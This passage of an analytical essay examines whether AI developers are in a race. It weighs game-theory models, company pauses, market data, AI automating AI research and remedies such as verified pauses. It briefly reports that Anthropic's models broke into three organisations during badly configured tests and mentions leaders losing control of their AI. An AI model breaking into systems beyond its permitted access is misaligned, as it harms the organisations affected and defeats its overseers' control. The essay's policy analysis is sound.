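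Anthropic paused too. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside organisations and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. But Anthropic had its own incidents to deal with, since its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Its pause is therefore not clear evidence of one company matching another's restraint.

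There is little sign that OpenAI's rivals slowed down in response to its autumn pause. Reuters (September 2026), in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, reported a launch on 22 September, during the pause. However, companies finish most of their training before a launch, so the date shows little about what Anthropic was training during the pause.

### What the pauses can tell us

A pause after an incident is consistent with almost any of the models. A company might stop because it fears a catastrophe that would hit everyone. It might stop because another accident would bring lawsuits, lost customers and investigations, as in the model where a setback hurts only the careless developer. Or it might need to repair its systems before it can safely use them again.

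A company also loses little from a short pause, even when it is racing hard for a prize. In Gan's baseline, a lab that delays for a month loses 2.75% of what it has at stake, so it would lose about 1% by delaying for 11 days. Its chance of the prize would fall from 33.3% to 32.7%. The pause would be worthwhile, even without an agreement with rivals, if it reduced the lab's risk of losing everything by more than about one percentage point. OpenAI's pauses were also partial, so they probably set it back less than complete halts of the same length would have.

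If rivals carried on as before, that would not settle much either, because it would fit both the emissions example and Gan's baseline, where a small cut by one party leaves the others' choices unchanged. Better evidence for a trust dilemma would be a company slowing down because a rival had done so, without an incident of its own, and speeding up again when the rival did.

OpenAI paused in August because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Its announcement did not mention competitors. OpenAI later pledged to slow or stop work on any system it could not sufficiently safeguard, and did not make this conditional on what rivals do. Keeping that pledge for many months while a rival overtook it would be much stronger evidence against the race models than an 11-day pause.

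### Trapped, or unafraid?

Companies may also be racing because they think the danger is small. In the race game, when the maximum risk is 10%, players earn more if both hurry than if both are careful. Companies that see themselves in that position would turn down an agreement to be careful even if somebody could enforce it. Similarly, labs in Gan's model would hurry without any prize if going at full speed carried less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe.

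The pauses give this explanation some support. OpenAI sped ahead while its systems seemed under control and slowed when they proved not to be. A company that raced only because it was trapped would have found it harder to stop alone. But OpenAI gave up so little by pausing that a trapped company could have paused too.

In May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also acknowledged that the danger is serious, signing a statement from the Center for AI Safety that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. However, signing a statement commits the signers to little, and they can warn about AI in general while remaining confident in their own companies. Fear of AI can even be a reason to hurry, as in Tan's saviour premium.

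The competition may also leave mostly optimists in charge, because people who think the risk is high are less likely to start an AI company or stay at one. A few optimists can be enough to set the pace, as in the earlier example of two states that disagreed about the danger and both raced. Some developers may therefore race because they think the risk is low, and others because they feel they have to keep up.

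The competitor clauses are harder to explain by low perceived risk alone. A company that thought its safeguards unnecessary could weaken them without waiting for a rival to fall short or catch up. Making them depend on what rivals do makes more sense if the company sees some value in the safeguards and expects to lose ground by being the only one to keep them. The same is true of requests for joint limits, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 for companies to coordinate their pace. A company that thought the risk was low would have little reason to ask for this, unless it expected the limits to hold back its rivals more than itself.

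## Is there really a prize that only the first developer can win?

A company that relaxes its safeguards when a rival draws near must expect to lose something by falling behind. It may fear losing customers, while a government in the same position may fear losing its independence. A company can lead its market, earning more than any rival, without having strategic dominance, which is the ability to force rivals, including governments, to do what it wants. Google, for example, has handled roughly nine in ten of the world's web searches for over a decade but has no such power over the French government.

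Google also started years after Yahoo and AltaVista, so one company can take nearly all of a market without being first. A prize for the best product rewards effort too, but it gives a developer less reason to skip a month of testing than a prize for arriving first does.

### What leaders expect from winning

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, its programme for winning a race for "global dominance" in AI. The administration argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem (roughly, the developers, chip makers, cloud services and customers that depend on one another) will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, according to an annotated extract from the think tank CNAS (*America's AI Action Plan*, 2025). In his preamble, quoted in a Harvard Kennedy School summary, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological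 dominance".

These benefits depend mostly on the size of a country's AI ecosystem, not on whether it came first. A country with the second-largest ecosystem would still earn money from it and have some say over standards. The administration compares the AI race to the space race, which it says America won. But the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and put the first person into orbit, so those early leads did not settle the contest. Burrows adds in *Beyond the Space Race* that the space race had clear milestones, such as the moon landing, while AI improves continuously and nobody agrees on a definition of AGI. He thinks a first mover's advantage in AI may be short-lived.

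Others describe a winner-take-all prize. The commentator Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026 by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) collects similar views. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival would be at stake.

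Company founders' views are harder to classify. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition between the United States and China, warns that the word "race" can falsely suggest a finish line. Anthropic expects competition to continue in four areas: the most capable models, their use at home, their sale abroad, and political stability. It thinks China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. But it also argues that the United States could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if it acts soon, and that an advantage in computing power compounds into a "durable lead". Anthropic thus expects a prize for getting far enough ahead, and thinks the time to do so is limited.

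The company's chief executive does not consistently describe a single winner either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that holding back from AI altogether may leave it to authoritarian powers. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described a world where "a sizable number of actors" can build powerful AI.

Chinese official texts also mix the two prizes. The State Council's 2017 AI plan opens with a call to build a first-mover advantage and aims for world leadership by 2030. Its August 2025 "AI Plus" policy instead sets adoption targets for AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment showed it racing to AGI. Chinese state media do portray Washington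 as wanting a monopoly. According to Alberto, the *Global Times* described Amodei's proposed slowdown as an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance.

### A market where the lead keeps changing

OpenAI's early success with ChatGPT, released in November 2022, did not give it a lasting lead. The research group Epoch AI counted 17 changes in the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader stayed ahead for about seven weeks. Open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

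Leads this short do little to improve a lab's odds in Gan's model. In the baseline, a seven-week head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against one rival by about 1.13, and a four-month one by about 1.35. The 24-month lead that Anthropic wants for the United States would multiply them by 6.

Rankings cover only the models that companies release, though. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, that companies now acknowledge using their most capable systems internally. A company could lose its public lead every few weeks and still hold a longer lead with its unreleased models.

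The price of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $30 for every million tokens (word fragments) that customers sent to GPT-4. In July 2024 it charged 15 cents, or 99.5% less, for GPT-4o mini, which users of a public comparison site preferred to the original GPT-4. A winner that could shut out its rivals would not need to cut prices like this. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) suspects that competition from open models holds prices below what AI is worth to its users.

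Revenue has also grown at more than one company. According to Todd, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 8-fold annualised in the first part of 2026. OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. At those rates, a company that starts with an eighth of its rival's revenue would catch up in about two years.

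OpenAI's early start with the public does not seem to have stopped Anthropic from catching up. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, and Axios reported in late September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Karpf (2026), a critic of Amodei's plan, describes Anthropic in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* as currently winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row.

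OpenAI's sales grew while its share of the two companies' combined sales fell. These figures rule out the simple version of the prize, in which the first company takes the market and the next gets nothing. But that doesn't make the market a commons, because a company can care a great deal about its share.

### Will the market settle on one winner?

Developing the best models has become so expensive that only a few companies can afford it. Chatham House reports a projection by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that a future training run could need $100 billion of capital. It also cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend $527 billion worldwide in 2026. After first-quarter earnings, Tom's Hardware put the 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone at about $725 billion.

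Money can also widen a lead. Todd describes a flywheel in which a company with more revenue buys more computing power, builds better models and earns more revenue. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch them. But Anthropic caught up with OpenAI, which had more customers and more money. The flywheel did not prevent that, though it might protect both companies from new rivals.

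Lock-in, the difficulty customers face in switching, could also preserve a lead. In the marketplace data described earlier, the top models changed often, but some early users stayed. Companies that resell access to models seem to switch easily. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, points out in his ChinAI newsletter, in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, that the American search company Perplexity offers subscribers a model from China's Moonshot AI. A bank that has spent a year building its systems around one model would find it harder to switch, but perhaps not much harder if AI can rewrite its software.

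The commercial prize is large. According to Karpf, Anthropic has been boasting of a $30 trillion market ahead of its initial public offering. That figure, about a quarter of the world's yearly output, comes from a pitch to investors and covers what all possible customers might spend. Even a small share of it would give a developer reason to hurry.

So far the market looks more like the halibut fishery than a patent race. Companies gain in proportion to how far ahead they are, and those a little behind still earn a lot. If only two or three companies can survive, there are two or three prizes, and the pressure to cut corners should be greatest on the company about to drop out of the group and may be weaker on the leader. A company in fourth place would have the most to gain from skipping a month of tests, and it might also have the least money for safety research.

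### How a short lead could become decisive

Governments worry about a strategic advantage that customer numbers and prices cannot measure. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other areas big enough for "complete world domination".

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lay out a four-step argument that leads from this idea to a race. First, AGI is feasible soon. Second, whoever controls it while rivals do not can automate most labour, including research, and use the resulting wealth and technology to gain military superiority. Third, a country's safety then depends on who gets AGI first. Fourth, some other country is racing or soon will be. They note that without the second step, losing would be much less frightening, because the losers could catch up and could resist the winner together.

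Bostrom's argument depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes days, a rival a few months behind will be too late to catch up, but if it takes decades, several projects will probably make the transition together. A quick transition is most likely if AI speeds up AI research, so that each system helps to build the next.

The size of a leader's advantage depends on how much of the research AI can do. Suppose a developer reaches some level of ability six months before its rival, and from then on AI does half of its research work instantly while people do the rest at the old pace. Research then takes half the time, so in the six months before its rival reaches that level, the leader makes progress that would have taken a year at the old pace.

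| Share of research that AI does instantly | Speed of research | Progress during a six-month lead, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | 6 months |
| 50% | 2 times | 1 year |
| 90% | 10 times | 5 years |
| 99% | 100 times | 50 years |

Under Amdahl's law, the work that people still do limits how much automation can speed up research, so most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks. Over a six-month lead, going from no automation to half gains the leader six months of progress, and going from 90% to 99% gains 45 years. Even if AI has sped up research only modestly so far, a six-month lead could be worth far more later.

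If AI speeds up the leader's research, a rival six months behind reaches the same level six months later, and its research speeds up too. If the leader's progress then slows, because it runs short of chips or the easy discoveries run out, the rival closes most of the gap. The leader is far stronger for those six months, but it dominates permanently only if it uses them to stop the rival, for example by disabling its data centres. A decisive strategic advantage therefore requires both a large speed-up and a leader willing to act on it.

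### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI now does much of the work inside the leading companies. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic rates its research tasks on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised it, and no part of the work was fully autonomous. By November, OpenAI's researchers were using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday.

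These figures measure how much work AI does, which isn't the same as how much it speeds up research. For example, a researcher might set six agents to work on ideas that would not have been worth an hour of human time. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

Pistillo and colleagues also cite a more direct measure. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that internal AI systems had probably contributed. If AI caused all of that doubling, the second row of the table would apply, and a six-month lead would be worth a year of progress. AI's contribution is probably smaller, because spending on chips and staff also rose over the same period. AI may also help most with well-specified tasks.

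Companies' own impressions are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up their research. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case on the risks from automated research and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them by 19%. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may still misjudge how much time they save. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

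People are now often the slowest part of the process. In a 2026 post on LessWrong, Thomas Kwa models how work other than coding limits the gains from faster coding, though he says others at METR disagree with his conclusions. If coding takes half of researchers' time, making it instant can at most double their output. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. A company in a close race could go faster by letting AI approve its own work. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies to do this, even though it would weaken their control. The feedback that would make the prize more decisive would therefore also worsen the shared hazard.

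Computing power may limit AI progress more than the number of researchers does. Pistillo and colleagues cite researchers who think a company with the world's most brilliant staff but a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than companies do now. Millions of AI systems doing research would face a shortage of chips too, because they would need chips both to run and to do experiments.

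Differences in computing power matter more between countries than between companies. Two American companies with similar data centres are unlikely to stay far apart for long. Anthropic cites an analysis predicting that China's Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study estimated that the US would have about 11 times China's computing power if it tightened its export controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and is arguing for tighter controls, so it has a reason to choose high estimates. Still, a gap of that kind could last for years without anyone having reached AGI first.

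### Why a leader might not be able to dominate

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI would be decisive. They imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability. Racers seem to assume that reaching some level gives a developer power over everyone one level below, but a developer at level 30 may dominate one at level 15 and not one at level 29. Winning would then require a long lead, which the first developer to reach a given level would not necessarily have.

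They also give several reasons why rivals might not stay far behind:

- Pushing the frontier forward may keep getting harder, while followers can copy. Rivals can train their own models on a leader's answers, a method called distillation.
- Rivals can steal a finished model. On a scale of security from 1 to 5, where 5 would stop the most capable states, AI companies generally score 2 or 3.
- A state that fears permanent defeat could sabotage the leader's data centres or bomb them.
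- The leader may lose control of its own AI, and then no country has the prize.

None of these points is conclusive, as their proponents acknowledge. AI may help companies secure their systems before it helps spies break in. If the leader's research ran at 100 times the old speed, a model stolen a few months earlier might be far out of date. The prospect of sabotage reduces the prize only by making the race more dangerous, because the losing side has to attack to stop the winner from collecting it.

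Some of the evidence on copying comes from Anthropic, which wants to stop it. Anthropic attributes the small gap between Chinese and American models largely to distillation and to loopholes in export controls, and concludes that the United States could keep a long lead by closing off both. If so, the size of the lead depends as much on policy as on who arrives first, and a winner would have to keep enforcing its advantage.

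Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these doubts to revise the payoffs from racing. They start with the prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is worth 4 if the rival holds back and 2 to each side if both race. They lower the 4 to 3 because the winner may not dominate, and the 2 to 1 because of the dangers of a race.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | 0 |
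| You race | 3 | 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but in this table it is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a country unsure about its rival would still race. The game becomes a trust dilemma if racing alone is worth even slightly less than 3. Only the order of the payoffs matters in their argument, so the conclusion depends on whether the prize is slightly smaller or larger than they assume. They also point out that a country's choice affects its rival's, which a table of simultaneous choices leaves out.

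### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries gain power from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, more by spreading them through the whole economy than by inventing them first. Germany led in several sciences in the late nineteenth century, especially chemistry, but the United States overtook it in productivity because it trained many more ordinary engineers and spread machine-made, interchangeable parts across its industries.

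Such technologies have taken decades to spread. Ding found that electricity changed armies gradually, and mostly through communications, transport and supply rather than spectacular weapons. He therefore rejects Anthropic's claim that a state could put a new military AI capability into the field in weeks. He also doubts that China would win by adopting AI faster, because Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If Ding is right, the country that invents AGI gets a head start on the long process of spreading it, and others can begin soon afterwards.

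Ding concedes that AI might spread faster if it starts improving itself. But he cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising it. An army or a hospital would find this harder. One reader replied that Ding mentions self-improvement in a sentence and then dismisses it, although it is the reason people expect AI to differ from earlier technologies. A system able to do any job could also do the reorganising, so the history of electricity may be a poor guide to how AI will spread.

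Some uses of AI can also give a country an advantage before the technology spreads through its economy. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws on its own, went to selected partners in April 2026. Within a month, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025. A government that had such a model first could have used the same flaws to break into computers, without retraining its workforce. Ding responds that the exercise also showed that many of Mozilla's systems were fairly secure, and that AI may help defenders as much as attackers. Either way, the advantage of having the model first lasts only until somebody repairs the flaws. It could be very valuable in a crisis and still fall far short of world domination.

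### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it first tested one, until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. That four-year lead did not bring dominance, so a lead of a few months in AI might not either.

While the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin that June. Moscow also rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. The monopoly may have made Stalin more cautious, but it did not force him to withdraw.

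One reason is that the United States had few bombs. It had nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself bring surrender. The United States had the technology well before it had enough weapons to dominate. An AI developer might turn a lead into power faster, because it could run as many copies of a new system as its chips allowed. It would still depend on factories for more chips and for weapons.

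The monopoly also ended sooner than American officials expected. Days before the Soviet test, the CIA still thought the most likely date was mid-1953. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had passed the project's secrets to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design. The stolen plans saved the Soviet Union time, but it still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who stole a finished AI model would need only enough chips to run it.

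In a 2026 column for Arab News, the economist Kaushik Basu points out that atomic bombs have been used in war only while one country had them all. He argues that restraint took hold only after the Soviet Union got the bomb, and that the same may apply to AI. But American restraint began before rivals could retaliate in kind. The United States used no atomic bombs after August 1945, even during the Berlin blockade, when it still had a monopoly. It also used none in Korea, although it had hundreds when that war began in 1950 and the Soviet Union had a handful.

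The United States might also have dominated if it had tried harder. Some Americans, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it was ready. Successive presidents refused. A leader may therefore choose not to exploit its lead, but a rival cannot be sure of that in advance. The nuclear case also lacks the feature Bostrom's argument depends on, because atomic bombs do not help to design better atomic bombs.

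The strategic prize therefore looks less certain than the commercial one, but potentially much larger. Today's leads are too short and too easy to copy to give one company or country control over the others. If AI did nearly all AI research, and chips did not hold it back, a lead of a few months might be enough. Evidence from 2026 shows AI taking over more of the work, but it doesn't show research speeding up nearly enough for that.

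### Racing for a prize that may not exist

A developer may hurry even if it doubts that the prize exists. In the earlier example, three parties competed for a prize of 90 that certainly existed, and each chose an activity of 10 instead of 8. They would make the same choice if each saw only a one-in-ten chance that a prize of 900 existed, because the expected prize is the same. A developer therefore needs less evidence to hurry when it thinks more is at stake. Strategic dominance is about the largest prize imaginable, so even good arguments that no such prize exists may have little effect on a government's behaviour.

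The Manhattan Project began largely from a fear that Germany would build the bomb first. By 1942, Germany had given up on building one quickly, and in November 1944 American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that the German work was still at an early stage. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb, but the project continued and almost all of his colleagues stayed. By then the project had its own momentum, and the bomb had other possible uses, including in the war with Japan and the rivalry with Moscow.

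Belief in a prize can also spread between countries, because if one starts racing, its rival may take that as evidence that the prize is real and start racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI had yet begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between laboratories and many leading models were open. Some of these signs have weakened. By May 2026, according to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves.

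Investors can help create the prize. If they believe that one company will take the market, they will fund whichever company is ahead. It can then buy more chips and build better models, while the others run short of money. A company a few months behind could fail because investors expected it to, even if customers would have bought from it as well as from the leader.

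## Which remedies suit a contest, and which suit a commons?

The standard remedy for a commons problem is to charge for the harm. In the example with three emitters, an emitter deciding alone ignores 4 of the 6 in damage that each unit causes. Suppose an international fund charged 4 per unit and paid the money back in amounts that did not depend on anyone's emissions. Each emitter would then emit 4 units, the level the three would choose together, instead of 8.

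The fund's charge only has to make each emitter's last four units unprofitable. It doesn't have to offset the full 48 that an emitter gains from emitting 8 units.

### A carbon price and a club to defend it

A country can free-ride on other countries' carbon prices, just as it can on their emissions cuts, by not charging its own industry. William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) proposes a solution in which members of a club adopt a common minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In the three-emitter example, a country gains 8 by leaving while the others keep their carbon price, so a tariff that costs it more than 8 would keep it in the club.

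Nordhaus tested tariffs on non-members in a model with 15 regions. Without penalties, only agreements that required very little lasted. With tariffs of a few percent, a large club held together at a carbon price of $25 a tonne, but a price of $100 was much harder to sustain. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, used a narrower penalty. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined.

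A prize makes the charge much harder to set. When the three parties also compete for a prize of 90 and each keeps to 4 units, one more unit adds 5 to a party's expected winnings. The charge has to cancel that gain as well as cover the damage to the others.

| Prize | Activity of each party at a charge of 4 | Charge that brings each party down to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| 90 | 6.9 | 9 |
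| 360 | 11.2 | 24 |

A regulator can estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, though it is difficult. To set the right charge in a contest, it would also need to know how large a prize the parties expect and how much a small lead improves their chances. If the parties came to expect a larger prize, the old charge would be too low. A fixed limit of 4 units each would work whatever the size of the prize, provided somebody could enforce it.

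The gap is larger in Gan's model of three AI labs. By its formulas, if there were no prize to race for, a fee of about 0.17% of a lab's stake for each month it arrived early would keep it to the common rule's speed. With the prize, the fee would have to be about 2.7%, or 16 times as much. A lab with $1 trillion at stake would then pay $27 billion for each month it arrived early.

Liability is another way of charging for harm. Tan calculates that a player would no longer deploy too early if it alone had to pay twice one player's loss from a catastrophe. In his example, that payment is 200, and neither player would deploy until the prize was worth the danger to both. However, nobody could collect after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts. Tan replies that small and large disasters come from the same failures, so a developer that fears paying for the small ones will also take more care over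 the large ones. This assumes that developers cannot tell in advance which kind they are risking.

A tariff of a few percent would probably not restrain a government that expected AI to bring it world dominance, but losing access to advanced chips might. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) Such a group could limit access to chips to countries that accept limits on how fast they develop AI. The declaration's stated aims are to prevent theft, smuggling and economic coercion, so for now members can develop AI as fast as they like.

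### Sharing the prize

If the prize causes the rush, the parties could agree to share it. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why this is nearly always possible in principle. War is costly, so some peaceful division of the stakes should leave both sides better off than fighting. Even when the stakes cannot be split, as with a throne, one side can compensate the other with money or concessions, or they can take turns. Fearon therefore doubted that indivisible stakes explain many wars. He put more weight on private information and on commitment problems, in which a side cannot be trusted to keep a bargain once it has the power to break it.

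The division also must not depend on effort, since parties race just as hard for a larger share as for a better chance of winning everything. The halibut regulators met this condition by fixing each owner's share before the season began. In the three-party example, suppose the parties agree that the winner will put part of the 90 into a pool that all three split equally.

| Part of the prize pooled | Winner receives | Each loser receives | Activity of each party | Charge that brings each party down to 4 |
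|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Half | 60 | 15 | 9.1 | 6.5 |
| All | 30 | 30 | 8 | 4 |

Pooling the whole prize ends the contest, but each party still chooses 8, as a polluter would. Sharing the prize therefore still needs a charge or a limit alongside it, though a much lower charge is enough.

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes a way to shrink the prize. An AI company promises in advance to give away part of any profits above some enormous threshold, such as 1% of the world's output. The promise has a low expected cost because a company will probably never earn so much. In the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, companies often gain by signing, and more often when competition is more dangerous. The clause does little to shrink the prize for a government that wants military dominance, though, because it redistributes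 only profits.

A company might also abandon a promise like this. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to its nonprofit parent. In 2025, when profits that large no longer seemed far-fetched, it restructured and replaced the cap with ordinary shares.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a different promise: if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This would end a race at its most dangerous stage, when rivals are close. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is, and it would have to give up the most just when the promise took effect, so a rival would be unwise to slow down because of it.

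Governments could merge their programmes instead, but joint projects also rely on promises to share the benefits, which a partner can break. Britain began work on an atomic bomb before the United States and in 1943 folded its effort into the Manhattan Project. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. In 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the sharing of atomic secrets, and Britain had to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Britain was a close ally with a written agreement, and China and the United States would have less reason to trust each other's promises to share the benefits of AGI.

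Sharing the prize is more credible if it happens before anyone knows who has won. Companies could own parts of one another, so that each would profit whoever came first. Google already owns a minority stake in Anthropic, its competitor. Countries could spread a joint project's data centres across their territories, so that no partner could run the finished system without the others. Competition authorities would dislike the cross-ownership, and military leaders would dislike depending on other countries to run the system.

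### A common limit on speed

Sharing the prize would be less necessary if all AI developers slowed down equally, because they would stay in the same order and each would lose little. But a country that cuts emissions gives up electricity and steel even if every other country cuts too.

However, a party gains much more by cheating in a contest than in a commons. Breaking the three-party agreement to hold to 4 gains a party 8 without the prize and 26 with it. The gain would also last, because an AI developer caught after several years of secret training would still have the model. By contrast, factories, largely in eastern China, began producing CFC-11, a banned ozone-depleting chemical, around 2013. Scientists reported the rise in emissions in 2018, and emissions had fallen back by about 2019. The cheating did some damage to the ozone layer but gave China no lasting power over the other members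 of the treaty.

An agreement on AI therefore has to make cheating detectable while the other side can still respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long the other side has. In one scenario, two countries agree to a 36-month pause when one is six months ahead and the follower has been getting about 80% of its progress by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it closes the gap, so it would need 12 months to catch up in secret, twice its original lag.

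Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time, but if it is, both return to racing and get 1.0. A country therefore does no better by cheating if the chance of timely detection is at least 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Inspectors do not have to be very good to meet that threshold, but at 32% an attempt to cheat would still succeed about two times in three. The agreement relies on deterrence, so a government that misjudged its interests could defeat it.

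The pause gets harder to enforce over time because chips keep accumulating. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so a country that starts cheating later can catch up faster, and inspectors have less time to detect the cheating.

| Months into the pause | Time a secret programme needs to catch up | Average time inspectors can take to find it | Each country's payoff after paying for inspection |
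|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

A one-in-three chance of detection in time is enough, so the average time to detection can exceed the time needed to catch up. After about 19 months, inspection costs more than the agreement is worth, and the countries would rather race for a payoff of 1.0. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement would last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. A two-month delay in responding to a discovery shortens the agreement from 19 months to 11. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts about 25 months.

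These dates depend on payoffs that Gan made up for illustration, but the agreement eventually stops holding because computing power grows. The growth rate is one of the two inputs that change the date most. If computing power doubled every three months, the agreement would last only 11 months. A treaty that limited new data centres as well as training would presumably last longer. The AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China includes a five-year pause, so it would need either much cheaper inspection or a limit on new data centres too.

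Equal rivals would find an agreement harder to keep. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring. If two countries have equal ability, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. If a lead had to equal 12 months of full-speed progress to be decisive, an agreement between them could last about a year. If six months were enough, no agreement could start.

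Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. In the model's calculations, a follower that cheats from the start and overtakes the leader still finishes second, because the leader progresses much faster once it restarts. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little from cheating. Gan counts only the money spent on inspections, although governments may care more about what foreign inspectors would learn about their military secrets. Tan adds that verification works during development but becomes unstable near the end, when a final sprint could win everything. He proposes combining verification with sharing the prize.

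A limit that binds only one country can increase the danger. If the leader slows whenever its own risk reaches a ceiling, the risk from its systems falls from 75% to 65%. But the leader then spends longer at the stage when its models are most dangerous, and the follower, which is still racing, catches up and has dangerous models too. The total risk from both countries rises from 80% to 97%.

### Threatening the winner

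In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a remedy that needs no treaty. They argue that a state that saw a rival trying to gain dominance through AI would sabotage the attempt, first with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and ultimately by attacking data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from trying. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the superpowers' situation.

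In the three-party example, a two-thirds chance that sabotage will destroy the prize lowers its expected value from 90 to 30, and each party's activity falls from 10 to about 8.8. Pooling two thirds of the prize would slow the parties by the same amount, but each would still expect 30 from the prize, compared with 10 under sabotage. Threats of sabotage are thus a wasteful substitute for sharing, useful mainly to rivals who cannot trust each other to share. They also don't change each party's ordinary reasons for activity, so they don't reduce free-riding.

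To threaten sabotage, as to enforce a treaty, a state has to notice a rival's progress in time, but it has no inspectors to help. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everybody can see, while sabotage has to come before a breakthrough that might look like any other training run. If it's unclear how much progress should trigger sabotage, a state might attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

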